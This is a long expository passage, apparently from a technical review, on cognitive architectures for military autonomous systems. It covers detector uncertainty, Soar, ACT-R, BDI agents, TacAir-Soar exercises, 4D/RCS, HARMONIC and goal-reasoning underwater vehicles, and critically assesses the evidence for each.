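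The detector is reasonably accurate. In a test where half the vehicles were military trucks, 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. On this road military trucks are rare, so even a low error rate on the many ordinary vehicles produces false alarms that outnumber the correct ones. For 90 per cent of alarms to be right here, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,320 vehicles that don't trigger one are military trucks.

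If the reasoner stores "confirmed" instead of a probability, it can't match its response to the evidence. A 28 per cent chance easily justifies turning the camera for another look but is far too low to justify an attack, yet the rules for both actions would use the same "confirmed" fact.

The error also grows as rules build on each other. A rule might report a convoy whenever it finds three confirmed military trucks close together. Of three typical alarms, an average of 0.84 are real trucks, so the agent could report a convoy where there is none. Another rule could then predict when that convoy will reach the river.

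A subtler error is counting the same evidence twice, which can happen when the agent loses track of a fact's source. The drone might send its sighting to a shared database and later receive it back as though another aircraft had made it. If the agent treats this as independent confirmation from an equally good sensor, its estimate rises from 28 to 88 per cent without any new evidence.

### Ways to keep the uncertainty

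One remedy is to store the probability with the fact. Each rule can then have its own minimum probability, and later evidence can raise or lower the stored value. But a neural network's raw score may not match how often the network is right, so engineers have to correct it using test data. The calculation also requires the share of trucks on the road that are military, which may be unknown and which the enemy can change quickly.

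The arithmetic also takes a lot of computation, because twenty vehicles that may or may not be military have over a million possible combinations. Designers can simplify it by treating each vehicle as independent, but this doesn't hold for trucks in a convoy, where finding one makes others nearby more likely.

Another approach is to keep rival hypotheses. KERAIA, a framework for representing expert knowledge, includes several tools for this (Varey, Di Stefano and Han, 2025). "Dimensions" hold different versions of a situation. In the paper's naval example, one version uses only sensor data, and another assumes the worst intent for every ambiguous contact. "Forks" send the reasoning down different paths, so that a clearly identified threat leads to immediate action and an ambiguous contact to further investigation.

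KERAIA's language also comes with an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a long-established method that records which assumptions each conclusion depends on. If the drone's agent used this method and gave up the assumption that truck 2 was military, it could also withdraw its conclusion that the trucks were a convoy and its prediction that they would cross the river. But hypotheses multiply quickly, so the agent eventually has to discard some, and it may discard the true one.

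Of the three remedies, only tasking a second sensor brings in new information. Before any alarm, the odds that a vehicle is a military truck are 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies them by 19, the ratio of the detector's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate, giving 19 to 49. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become 361 to 49, a probability of about 88 per cent. If it does not, they return to 1 to 49.

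This works only if the sensors' errors are independent. A second photograph from the same angle might be wrong for the same reason as the first, so a radar reading or a view from the side would be more useful. Another look also takes time and fuel and may reveal the drone. The remedies depend on each other, because an agent that has stored "confirmed" has no reason to look again.

### What the builders tested

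Trafton and colleagues tested ACT-R/E on interaction with people rather than on finding military targets. A model learned to follow a person's gaze, and its results closely matched published data on infants aged 6 to 11 months. A robot learned hide and seek from spoken feedback and played it with visitors to the laboratory. It also coped with unfamiliar objects, but the team supplied their size and opacity, so the robot did not have to work out all their features by sight. The game was therefore a better test of reasoning about hiding places than of grounding.

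In a more controlled experiment, 22 people were interrupted while telling a story to a robot and then had to resume. For 11 of them, the robot used a model of human memory to predict whether the storyteller had lost their place. The robot helped everyone who seemed to need help and gave few unnecessary prompts. In a patrol scenario, a robot inferred that its partner was heading south because she had forgotten a change of orders, and reminded her to go west. Both results support the idea that a model of human thinking can make a robot more useful, but neither shows how well the robot would recognise a vehicle at a distance.

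The Navy's proposed architecture for mine countermeasures starts even further from the sensor. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Naval Mine Countermeasures (MCM)* (2011), the Navy SBIR programme, which funds research by small companies, called for proposals to speed up planning and replanning and to account better for uncertainty. It did not ask for a way to detect mines. At the time, staffs needed many people to turn a commander's intent into orders, and their process expressed uncertainty poorly.

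In response, Soar Technology proposed a design called TRUFAST. According to the proposal's abstract, which Navy SBIR also published, the system would detect and assess situations, recommend responses and explain the uncertainties behind them. This would at least let the staff see what is uncertain, but the abstract describes planned work and reports no test.

Another company funded under the call, Knexus Research, developed a planning tool named AMORE. Reisch (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Revolutionizes Mine Countermeasures Planning and Replanning*, explains that a plan starts from estimates of where the mines are, but crews may find different mines or different numbers of them. AMORE monitors these deviations and recommends changes to the plan. Knexus's president claimed that commanders could now develop courses of action in minutes instead of days. The company was testing the tool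 on data and criteria set by a Navy programme office, but Reisch gives no measured results. She calls AMORE an AI-based planning system, not a cognitive architecture, so it is weak evidence for the original idea.

KERAIA covers more of the chain, at least in a model. Varey and colleagues used it to represent a naval scenario in which the system fuses and classifies data from radar and sonobuoys, floating devices that detect submarines by sound. The system then consults an intelligence database, assesses the threat, compares it with the fleet's position and sends a recommendation to the command centre. Each step leaves a record that a person can inspect afterwards.

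The evaluation was mostly qualitative. Varey and colleagues measured how much code each method needed to represent the naval scenario, and reported a weighted total of 27 for KERAIA against estimates of 48 to 100 for five alternatives. Shorter code may be easier to maintain, but code length does not measure how many contacts a system would identify correctly. They also modelled faults in a water treatment plant and built a program for playing the board game RISK that beat simple computer opponents. A simulator reported the state of the board, so the program did not have to determine whether an army was present. Varey and colleagues list the connection to deep learning for perception as an open research area.

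### When expectations guide perception

What the agent already knows can make perception faster and more accurate. If the drone's orders concern trucks, it can search the road before the fields. If it has just lost truck 2 behind trees, it can look where the truck should come out. Laura Hiatt of the Naval Research Laboratory gives an example in Jontz and Seffers's *Rise of the Machine IQ*: a round orange object in a kitchen is probably a fruit, but the same shape in a children's play restaurant is probably a toy ball.

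Lawson, Hiatt and Trafton (2014), in *Leveraging Cognitive Context for Object Recognition*, used computational models of cognition to supply this sort of context, which improved recognition on a small set of objects. Oltramari (2023) illustrates the same principle with a detector that returns the label "elephant" when the object may be only a picture of one. Sight can also influence movement. Harrison and Trafton, in *Cognition for action*, extended ACT-R so that seeing an object primes related actions. The extended model reproduced a small effect known from human experiments, and did so both in simulation and on a humanoid robot.

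The same mechanism can make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a false alarm leads the drone's agent to expect a convoy and raise its estimate of the share of military trucks from 2 to 20 per cent. The agent then calculates that the next alarm is about 83 per cent likely to be right, but if there is no convoy, the true figure is still 28 per cent. The agent may count the second alarm as evidence of a convoy, even though that alarm looked convincing because the agent already expected one. It may also keep the camera on the suspect vehicles and miss evidence elsewhere that would correct the mistake.

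In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The Navy's investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of the evidence to fit an expected attack. Software wouldn't distort an altitude reading because of stress, but a rule that discounts evidence against a label the agent has already stored could have much the same effect.

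Designers can reduce the danger by storing the sensor's evidence separately from the expectation. The agent can then recalculate without the expectation and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. It can also point its camera some of the time at places where it expects to find nothing, though it then watches its main target less closely.

### Decoys and unfamiliar conditions

Error rates measured in one place may not hold in another. If a dusty road lowered the drone detector's sensitivity to 80 per cent and doubled its false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, only about 14 per cent of its alarms would be right. Unless someone noticed the change, the agent would keep using the old figure of 28 per cent.

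In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with a target recognition algorithm that did well on images like those in its training data. When the images came from a different sensor at a different angle, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence stayed near 90 per cent. Passing the algorithm's probabilities to the reasoner would not have helped in this case, because they were wrong.

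Newer trials don't show how common such failures are. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in which small drones searched for targets beyond the soldiers' line of sight. A drone launched, flew to the area, searched it and reported the targets it detected without further human involvement. A squad leader praised the system, which the Army had not yet fielded. Lafontaine, who writes for the Army centre that helped develop it, gives no accuracy figures and mentions no trial against decoys or camouflage. The exercise shows that soldiers can use the technology and like it, but not whether its detections are correct.

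Decoys are harder to deal with than dust because an enemy designs them to cause the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 vehicles are convincing decoys, and the detector flags them as often as it flags real trucks. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 28 to 22 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree had looked like the strongest remedy, but it loses most of its value if the decoys also fool the second sensor, because the share of double alarms that are correct then falls from 88 to 47 per cent.

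Stored knowledge might help an agent tell decoys from real vehicles. An agent with episodic memory could notice that a truck has not moved for three days, has left no tracks and has had no visitors, and a rule could then lower the probability that the truck is real. Someone would have to write that rule or the agent would have to learn it, and an enemy who knew about it could tow the decoys around at night.

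## How the agent reasons and chooses

Once the agent has a description of the situation in working memory, it must choose its next step. Soar, ACT-R and belief-desire-intention agents do this in different ways, and armed forces have funded work on all three.

Suppose a crewless patrol aircraft is following a set route over the sea when its radar picks up an unidentified vessel, contact 7, about 40 kilometres off the route. The aircraft can continue along the route or turn aside to identify the vessel.

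### How Soar compares candidate steps

Soar treats each candidate step as an operator and uses separate rules to propose it, compare it with alternatives, and carry it out. Laird explains that older rule-based systems select and fire a single rule each cycle, so the reason for an action cannot be separated from the action itself. In Soar, a programmer can add a new reason for identifying vessels without changing the rules that turn the aircraft.

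The cycle starts when the radar report puts contact 7's position and speed into working memory. All matching rules then fire in parallel. One rule concludes that the vessel is inside the patrol area, and another that the aircraft has enough fuel for an 80-kilometre detour. Those conclusions allow two more rules to fire, one proposing to continue the route and the other to identify contact 7. Each proposal comes with an "acceptable" preference, which only marks the Soar operator as available.

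Evaluation rules then add preferences that rank the proposed Soar operators. A preference can rate one operator as better than another or equal to it, mark one as best or worst, or reject one. It can also give the agent's expected reward as a number. In this case, one rule might rank identifying a vessel above continuing whenever the vessel is inside the patrol area, while another might reject any detour that would leave less than 10 per cent of the fuel.

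When no more rules match, Soar selects the identification operator, and the aircraft turns. If the preferences had made the two operators equally good, the agent could have picked one at random, according to the Soar manual.

A proposal lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. If contact 7 broadcasts its identity a minute later, the proposal to identify it disappears and the architecture deselects that Soar operator. The agent therefore reacts to changes without a separate instruction to look for them. This can also make it switch repeatedly between actions. If the fuel estimate fluctuates around the 10 per cent limit, the aircraft may turn towards the vessel and away again several times, unless the programmer has built a margin into the rules.

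### Impasses and chunking

Now suppose no evaluation rule covers a vessel this far from the route. Soar cannot rank the two proposals, so it reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. The same decision cycle runs there, with the original situation still available.

The agent can break the tie by lookahead, trying each Soar operator on an internal copy of the situation. Suppose the aircraft has 40 per cent of its fuel left. If it continues, it lands with 26 per cent and one vessel unidentified. If it makes the detour, it lands with 14 per cent and has identified the vessel. A rule that ranks an identification above spare fuel, as long as the reserve stays intact, then creates a preference for the detour. This preference resolves the tie in the original decision, so Soar removes the substate.

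Soar can then store the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces the preference back through the rule firings that led to it. The facts those rules tested in the original situation become the new rule's conditions, and the preference becomes its action. The new rule might read: if an unidentified vessel is in the patrol area and a detour would leave more than the reserve, prefer to identify it. The next time those conditions hold, the agent makes the choice without an impasse. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes chunking as a form of explanation-based learning, which generalises from a worked example by keeping the facts that explain its outcome.

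The new rule keeps any flaws in the reasoning it replaces. If the agent didn't consider a missile battery on the nearby coast during lookahead, the rule has no condition about missile batteries, and the agent will prefer the detour even within range of one. The mistake is also harder to catch than before, because the agent no longer opens a substate in which it might have used other knowledge.

Soar needs only one episode to create a rule that works from then on. ACT-R's nearest equivalent merges two rules that fire in sequence, and Laird notes that the merged rule starts with a low value and has to be learned repeatedly before it displaces the originals. To model human learning closely, his group had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition. The slower method has some appeal for a military agent because a single misleading episode would do less damage.

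An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, or when the agent has selected a Soar operator that it cannot carry out directly. For example, no single motor command can carry out "Identify contact 7", so in the substate the agent selects smaller Soar operators, such as turning, descending and aiming the camera. Some of those may need substates of their own, which is how a Soar agent builds a hierarchy of goals. The same kind of impasse can arise because the aircraft has not finished turning, in which case the agent should wait.

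*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) stresses that Soar represents each failure as a particular type of impasse, which gives the agent a starting point for repairing it. *CogRec* (2025), a consumer recommendation system, passes the impasse to a language model outside the architecture. But Soar can only detect missing or conflicting knowledge, so if a wrong rule clearly favours the wrong step, the agent will take that step without an impasse.

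### Memory and choice in ACT-R

ACT-R fires one production rule per cycle, and its choices depend heavily on numbers attached to memories and rules. (ACT-R's researchers also use the word "chunk", but for an item in memory, not a learned rule.) Suppose the patrol aircraft's memory holds the fact that a fishing fleet works near the next waypoint. The agent's chance of recalling it depends on the fact's activation, which begins with a base level:

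B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the number of seconds since the agent used the fact, and d, normally set to 0.5, controls how quickly the effect of each use fades. If the agent used the fact 10 and 100 seconds ago, the two terms are 0.316 and 0.1, and B is ln(0.416), or about −0.88. The full activation, A, is B plus a contribution from whatever the agent is currently attending to.

The agent retrieves the fact only if its activation, which includes random noise, is above a threshold τ. With s as the size of the noise, the probability is:

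P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, the probability of retrieval is about 0.58. If another 100 seconds pass without any use, B falls to about −1.80 and the probability to 0.12. If the agent had instead used the fact a third time one second ago, the probability would be 0.97. Retrieval time also depends on activation and is proportional to e^−A. With the usual scaling factor of one second, a successful retrieval takes about 2.4 seconds in the first case and 6 in the second.

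Such forgetting can be useful to engineers as well as psychologists. A patrol aircraft accumulates thousands of sightings, and yesterday's position for a moving ship is usually misleading. As the activation of old sightings fades, the agent stops considering them, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of sighting.

There is some evidence that the formula describes not only human memory but also how likely information is to come up again in the world. In 1991 John Anderson, who created ACT-R, and Lael Schooler examined words in New York Times headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and the decline had much the same shape as human forgetting. An enemy might not follow this pattern. A minefield that nobody has mentioned for a month is still as dangerous, but its activation will be very low. A designer could keep such facts on a map outside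 the memory system, or have the agent rehearse them.

ACT-R chooses between rules by their utility, which it learns from rewards:

new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility)

The learning rate α is usually 0.2. Suppose the rules "identify first" and "continue first" both have a utility of 4. The agent identifies a vessel and quickly receives a reward of 10, which raises the utility of "identify first" to 4 + 0.2 × 6, or 5.2. The choice also includes noise, so the agent doesn't always pick the rule with the higher utility. At a noise setting of 0.5, it would now choose identification about 85 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. This variation is useful in a simulated opponent because trainees can't learn to predict exactly what it will do. On a real aircraft, a designer would probably set the noise to zero once the agent had finished learning.

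Delayed rewards cause a more awkward problem. Laird explains that when a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward, after subtracting from the new reward the number of seconds since that rule fired. This works for laboratory tasks, which last a few seconds. If it took 20 minutes to reach contact 7, the reward of 10 would become −1,190, and a successful identification would lower the rule's utility to about −235. The modeller would have to use much larger rewards, or give them at intermediate points such as the first camera image.

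### Keeping a plan or dropping it

After the patrol aircraft turns towards contact 7, it will receive new information for the next 20 minutes and has to decide how much of it justifies changing its plan. Belief-desire-intention agents are designed around this problem.

The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly home tonight has already decided to go and is working out how. In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, developed this into a design for software. The agent's beliefs are its description of the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to.

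Programmers supply a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must be true for it to apply, and a list of steps. The arrival of contact 7 might trigger two plans, one to approach and photograph the vessel and another to ask a nearby ship to look. The agent discards any plan whose condition is false, chooses one of the rest and carries out its first step. It then checks for new events before the next step. A step can itself be a goal, such as "get a clear view", and the agent chooses a method only when it reaches that step and has the weather data. If a method fails, the agent can try another before giving up the goal.

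Rao and Georgeff distinguished agents by what makes them drop an intention. A blindly committed aircraft would pursue contact 7 until it believed it had identified the vessel, even if the fuel ran out. A single-minded one would also stop if it believed that identification was impossible, but it would continue after headquarters cancelled the request, because the task would still be possible. An open-minded one would stop after the cancellation too, because it would no longer have the goal. Only the open-minded aircraft seems suitable for military use, though it depends on having correct beliefs, since a false report that the vessel had sunk would also end the search.

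An agent also needs a rule for how often to reconsider its plans. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which finished a plan before thinking again, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step, in a simple grid world where opportunities appeared and disappeared. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted less time deliberating, and cautious ones did better when it changed quickly. A patrol aircraft may fly for hours while little changes and then face a few minutes of rapid change, so a fixed setting will be wrong for part of the flight.

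A belief-desire-intention agent keeps its plan until a condition for dropping it is met, so programmers have to specify those conditions. Soar's default is nearly the opposite. It drops an operator when the operator's supporting conditions disappear, so programmers have to write those conditions so that the operator persists when it should. Either kind of agent can imitate the other with enough work. The builders of a Soar agent that played a military commander found that, besides producing a plan, the agent had to monitor the plan's execution and repair it when it failed. Monitoring and repair required a current world model.

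Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation used belief-desire-intention agents in the 1990s to study air combat. Its simulation system, SWARMM, ran on the Melbourne institute's agent software, dMARS. Conventional code calculated the movements of aircraft and missiles, while the agents made the pilots' decisions. Analysts used the system for operational analysis, such as comparing tactics for the F/A-18 fighter, so they needed to change a tactic and run the same engagement many times. dMARS displayed plans as diagrams, which people who knew air combat could read and criticise without being programmers. The results showed how a tactic would fare if pilots behaved as the plans described, but more runs couldn't establish whether real pilots would behave that way.

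### TacAir-Soar

TacAir-Soar, an agent that flew simulated aircraft for the US military, remains the largest test of these ideas in an exercise. It was meant to reduce the number of people needed to run exercises. In the early 1990s, simulated vehicles in American exercises could drive in formation or engage an enemy, but a human controller had to step in for anything harder, and training a controller took about six months. Plans for the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 exercise called for about 50,000 simulated vehicles and other units, with money for perhaps 1,000 human participants. DARPA wanted agents that could control the remaining units without human help.

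Work on the pilots began in 1992 at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California, and Carnegie Mellon was involved in the early stages. *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993) describes an early version. The researchers interviewed former pilots and radar intercept officers, then tried to encode both the tactics and the reasons behind them.

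Jones and colleagues' main example was the interception of an aircraft that flies straight and doesn't fight back. The fighter has a long-range, a medium-range and a short-range missile, and should plan for each shot to miss. It therefore approaches slightly to one side of the target's path, which leaves room to turn in behind for the short-range shot. A simple rule could make the agent keep that distance at the right moment, but Jones and colleagues wanted it to reason from the purpose of that distance, so that it could recover if it had drifted off course or missed an earlier shot. They hoped sensible variations would then emerge in situations nobody had programmed.

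By 1997 the system had roughly 5,200 production rules. Its Soar operators formed a hierarchy that ran from whole missions down to individual cockpit actions. A fighter defending an airfield might have five goals active at once: carry out the patrol, intercept the intruder, use the medium-range missile, reach a position from which it can hit, and turn to a particular heading. A change in the situation could affect any level. A small change in the target's course altered the heading, while a second intruder could change the choice of tactic. The 1993 version kept knowledge about radar separate from knowledge about tactics, so a programmer could describe a better radar once and the tactical decisions would adjust.

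The automated pilots talked to each other and to people over simulated radio. A wingman followed its leader's orders to change formation or attack a particular aircraft, and pilots could receive new missions in flight. In a 1998 demonstration, software converted a human controller's speech to text for the agents and converted their answers to speech. The vocabulary was limited, but military pilots already use a restricted set of standard phrases on the radio. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison's *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* reports that a new human pilot could lead an automated wingman into simulated combat after practicing the vocabulary for five minutes.

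They also describe a case in which a pilot's wording was less precise. The wingman drifted out of sight, and when the pilot ordered a turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the call, asked for an authentication code and kept flying the same way. It was correctly following a procedure for orders from an unknown source, but it evidently didn't use the context from which a human wingman would have known who was speaking.

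### The 1997 exercise and what followed

Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour exercise. By then, it could perform most of the missions that such aircraft fly. It successfully flew over 95 per cent of its 722 assigned sorties.

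That is an impressive result for software running continuously at this scale, and it is good evidence that the rules covered ordinary missions. But the overall percentage does not show whether the failures came from poor decisions, computer faults, bad orders or enemy fire. Each would need a different remedy, and only poor decisions would be direct evidence against the architecture's reasoning.

Smaller exercises show some of the ways sorties could go wrong. In November 1994 an early version took part in an exercise with about 2,000 simulated units at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. Missile batteries that its developers hadn't known existed shot down some of its aircraft, and human opponents behaved in ways the developers hadn't anticipated. The agents also shot down some human pilots.

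In July 1998 TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties over five days in RoadRunner 98, an Air Force exercise in which it fought beside people in cockpit simulators. Its aircraft were supposed to attack air defences and airfields while F-16 pilots in training escorted them. When the escorts failed to protect them, they had to abandon their main task and defend themselves. If the aircraft sent against the air defences turned away, ground fire would probably destroy the bombers behind them, and the airfield would survive and could launch more fighters.

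For the first two days, the automated aircraft shot down more enemy planes than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues saw this as a sign of the system's flexibility but a poor result for the mission, because the aircraft were too busy chasing fighters to do their own job. By the end of the week the trainees had improved, and the automated aircraft almost always reached their targets. Because the automated aircraft's success depended partly on the people around them, a success rate alone is difficult to carry over from one exercise to another.

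None of these exercises tested perception. The simulator gave the agents altitude as a number, such as 10,000 feet, rather than as a picture of an altimeter, and it gave them radar contacts as numbers and symbols too. The interface modelled some limits on what a pilot could sense, so the agents could be surprised, as they were by the missile batteries. But they never had to cope with a real detector's false alarms, and a 95 per cent success rate with clean symbols does not guarantee any minimum level of performance with noisy ones.

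The standard of success was also limited, since the aim was to execute the assigned missions believably. In RoadRunner 98, a pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with one of the automated aircraft by mistake and followed it until an exercise controller intervened. Nielsen and colleagues cite this as evidence that TacAir-Soar's behaviour was hard to distinguish from a human's. Nielsen worked for the company that was bringing the system into service. The incident involved only one confused pilot looking at an image of an aircraft, so it is better evidence about the system's flying than about its decisions. The same laboratory's detailed graphics also showed jerky corrections in flight that more casual observers had missed.

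### The work of writing and maintaining the rules

If development began in 1992 and produced 5,200 rules by the autumn of 1997, the team added an average of about 1,000 rules a year, or 20 a week. Each rule could require an interview with an expert, a decision about how to represent the answer, and tests of how it affected rules that already worked. The rules covered only one profession, which had unusually thorough written doctrine. Developers began a separate agent, Helo-Soar, for army helicopters.

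A large rule base is hard to maintain because its rules can interact. A set of 5,200 rules contains about 13.5 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but no programmer can check them all by hand, and in Soar many rules can fire at once. The 1993 design reduced the problem by grouping rules around goals and subjects, but some interactions remained because the groups had to influence each other for the agent to fly sensibly. Researchers later tried to add a form of self-monitoring to TacAir-Soar, with tests to detect signs of an error, diagnose the likely cause and suggest a recovery.

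The developers built good tools for understanding the rules. They linked each rule to the doctrine, documents or expert interviews that supported it, so that a reviewer could see why it was there. Reviewers could also inspect an agent's decisions while it ran. The experts found the list of inputs hard to interpret, so the developers built a graphic display that showed each pilot agent's view of the situation beside the decision it had reached. People can inspect only a sample of an agent's behaviour, so their reviews do not replace formal verification, which tries to prove properties of the rules mathematically.

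Letting the agents learn would have been the obvious way to reduce the work. In 1993 Jones and colleagues expected the agents to learn, and listed learning among the reasons for choosing Soar. But the deployed agents flew with fixed knowledge. This made sense for training, because an instructor who repeats a scenario wants the opponent to behave the same way each time, and an agent that learned could add rules that the experts had not approved.

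Chunking could also slow an agent down as it learned. In 1990 Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom had shown that some learned rules take longer to match than the reasoning they replace. A pilot agent could tolerate little of this slowdown because it had to keep up with a real-time simulation. And chunking would have helped with only part of the problem, because it draws on knowledge the agent already has. It can turn slow reasoning about a familiar missile into a fast rule, but it can't supply a new missile's range.

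That knowledge came from people, and few people have ever understood both air combat and Soar. Language models may reduce the shortage. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a system that uses them to write Soar rules from ordinary language, though someone would still have to judge whether the rules were right.

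## How decisions become action in vehicles and robots

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres while its planner thinks for two seconds. If a tree has fallen across the track 30 metres ahead, the vehicle reaches it before the plan is ready. Faster computers only partly solve this problem, because planning the next hour requires comparing far more possibilities than deciding to brake. The vehicle travels a metre during a single decision cycle at the human rate of 50 milliseconds, and an agent that resolves an impasse by lookahead may need dozens of cycles.

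Most designers therefore split the work between layers that run at different speeds. Suppose an uncrewed scout vehicle has orders to reach a hilltop by two o'clock without using the main road. The deliberative layer picks a route through the woods and passes down a goal and constraints: reach the ford by 1.20, stay off the main road, and keep below a certain speed. It can take several seconds to do this because the vehicle is already following an earlier plan.

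A middle layer turns the route into a sequence of skills the vehicle already has, such as following a track, crossing shallow water and stopping below a crest. It checks that each skill has finished before starting the next. The reactive layer controls the steering, throttle and brakes many times a second. When its sensors detect the fallen tree, it brakes without input from the planner.

Reports then travel back up the layers. The reactive layer reports that it has stopped for an obstacle, and the middle layer tries to steer the vehicle around it. If that fails, the middle layer reports the track as blocked, and the deliberative layer searches for another route. If the report contained only "stopped", the planner might send the vehicle down the same track again.

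### An early military design: 4D/RCS

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, developed a detailed version of this idea for the Army Research Laboratory's Demo III programme. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a reference model for military uncrewed vehicles. The model has many more than three layers, but every layer uses the same kind of node. Each node interprets sensor data, maintains a world model, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of possible actions, and plans and carries out behaviour. It takes a command from the node above and breaks it into a plan of about ten steps for each node below.

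The levels differ mainly in how far they look ahead. The last column below is calculated for a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second.

| Level | Plans ahead | New plan about every | Distance covered between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo: single actuators | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 10 centimetres |
| Primitive: steering, braking and speed together | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 1 metre |
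| Subsystem: driving around obstacles | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds | 10 metres |
| Vehicle: the whole machine's tactics | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 100 metres |
| Section: several vehicles | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1.2 kilometres |

Further levels correspond to the platoon, company and battalion, where plans cover 24 hours. The hierarchy copies the Army's chain of command so that commanders will find it familiar. A human operator can step in at any level to halt the vehicle, change its priorities or steer it.

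Maps for longer planning horizons cover more ground at a coarser resolution. In the Demo III design, the primitive level's map has a range of 5 metres and a resolution of 4 centimetres, while the vehicle level's has a range of 500 metres and a resolution of 4 metres. Each range spans 125 cells, so a longer range doesn't require a bigger map in memory. These figures suit a vehicle moving at about 10 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, it would reach the edge of the subsystem level's 50-metre map in two and a half seconds, halfway through that level's plan. Albus and colleagues call the timings illustrative, and a faster vehicle would need different ones.

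A lower level first tries to correct a deviation itself and passes it up only if it can't. A higher level may then revise the plan or the goal. Some roboticists of the period, notably Rodney Brooks, preferred purely reactive machines with no internal model of the world. Albus and colleagues objected that such a machine can't combine what it senses now with what it sensed earlier or knew beforehand. It would brake for the tree but wouldn't remember the blocked track on the way back.

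4D/RCS is mostly a specification, so it provides limited evidence that the design works. Albus and colleagues credit the US Department of Defense's Demo programmes with demonstrating increasing levels of vehicle autonomy. In *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Albus (2002) concluded that the theory was sound and that the design could support much higher performance. As the design's lead author, he was giving an opinion of his own work.

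### A recent design: HARMONIC

*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent layered architecture, partly funded by the Office of Naval Research, that connects a language-using cognitive agent to a robot's controls. The paper argues that Soar, which works one step at a time, and ACT-R, which runs at a human pace, are too slow to control a robot directly. In the paper's design, a strategic layer called OntoAgent interprets what people say, chooses goals and manages plans, while a tactical layer handles movement.

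The tactical layer uses behaviour trees, which are branching sets of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly from left to right. Collision avoidance is on the far left, followed by the robot's own needs, the commanded action, and fallback behaviour such as random exploration. A command from the strategic layer therefore can't make the robot hit a wall it has detected.

One team ran a demonstration both on a simulated ship and with a real robot arm on a table. A mechanic tells the robot that an engine is overheating, and the robot suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat. When he asks for a new thermostat, the robot detects that it lacks details it needs for the search, asks him for them, and then fetches the part. The team had labelled objects with QR codes that linked to their features, which removed most of the difficulty of grounding.

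In the other demonstration, a ground robot led a drone in a search for lost keys. According to the paper's abstract, both systems ran on physical robots, but the paper describes the key search only in a simulated apartment. Oruganti and colleagues evaluated their work qualitatively because, they say, few comparable systems exist. They also say that the tactical layer assures safety, but they give no count of collisions or failed attempts. The demonstrations are good evidence that the layers can work together, but much weaker evidence that they do so reliably.

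### When the agent changes its goal

Sometimes a vehicle's original goal no longer makes sense, and a better route won't help. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes the US Naval Research Laboratory's work on agents that can choose a new goal. Underwater vehicles are an obvious use, because they may be out of contact with their operators for weeks.

The laboratory's basic method has four steps:

1. The agent predicts what it should observe after each action and compares this with what it does observe.
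2. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a goal that suits the explanation.
4. It ranks the new goal against the others and plans for the most important.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented ARTUE, an early agent of this kind, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. If the tolerance for departures from what the agent expects is too tight, it treats every current that nudges the vehicle as a surprise, and if the tolerance is too loose, it misses real trouble.

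Aha's group later put an adapted version on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle and sent it to survey part of Chesapeake Bay. During the survey, a surface vessel came into range. If the agent detected only engine noise, it noted the vessel and carried on. If it also detected sonar pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey when the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

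The vessel was simulated even in the in-water trials, which took place in a calm bay. There were only six trials, and a vehicle that failed one time in ten would still pass six in a row about half the time. The team had also decided in advance that retreat was the right response to pings, so the trials tested whether the agent could recognise when to adopt a known goal, which is much easier than devising a sensible new one.

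The laboratory also built a simulated wingman for air combat. In 200 simulated engagements between teams of four aircraft, it won 165 and lost 5 against an existing agent that fighter pilots had helped to design. Against a copy of itself with simplified components, it won 127 and lost 50. The second comparison is more informative because it controls for differences between the wingman and the existing agent. However, the simplified copy had also lost other abilities, such as predicting what opponents would do, so the ability to change goals can explain only part of the wingman's advantage.

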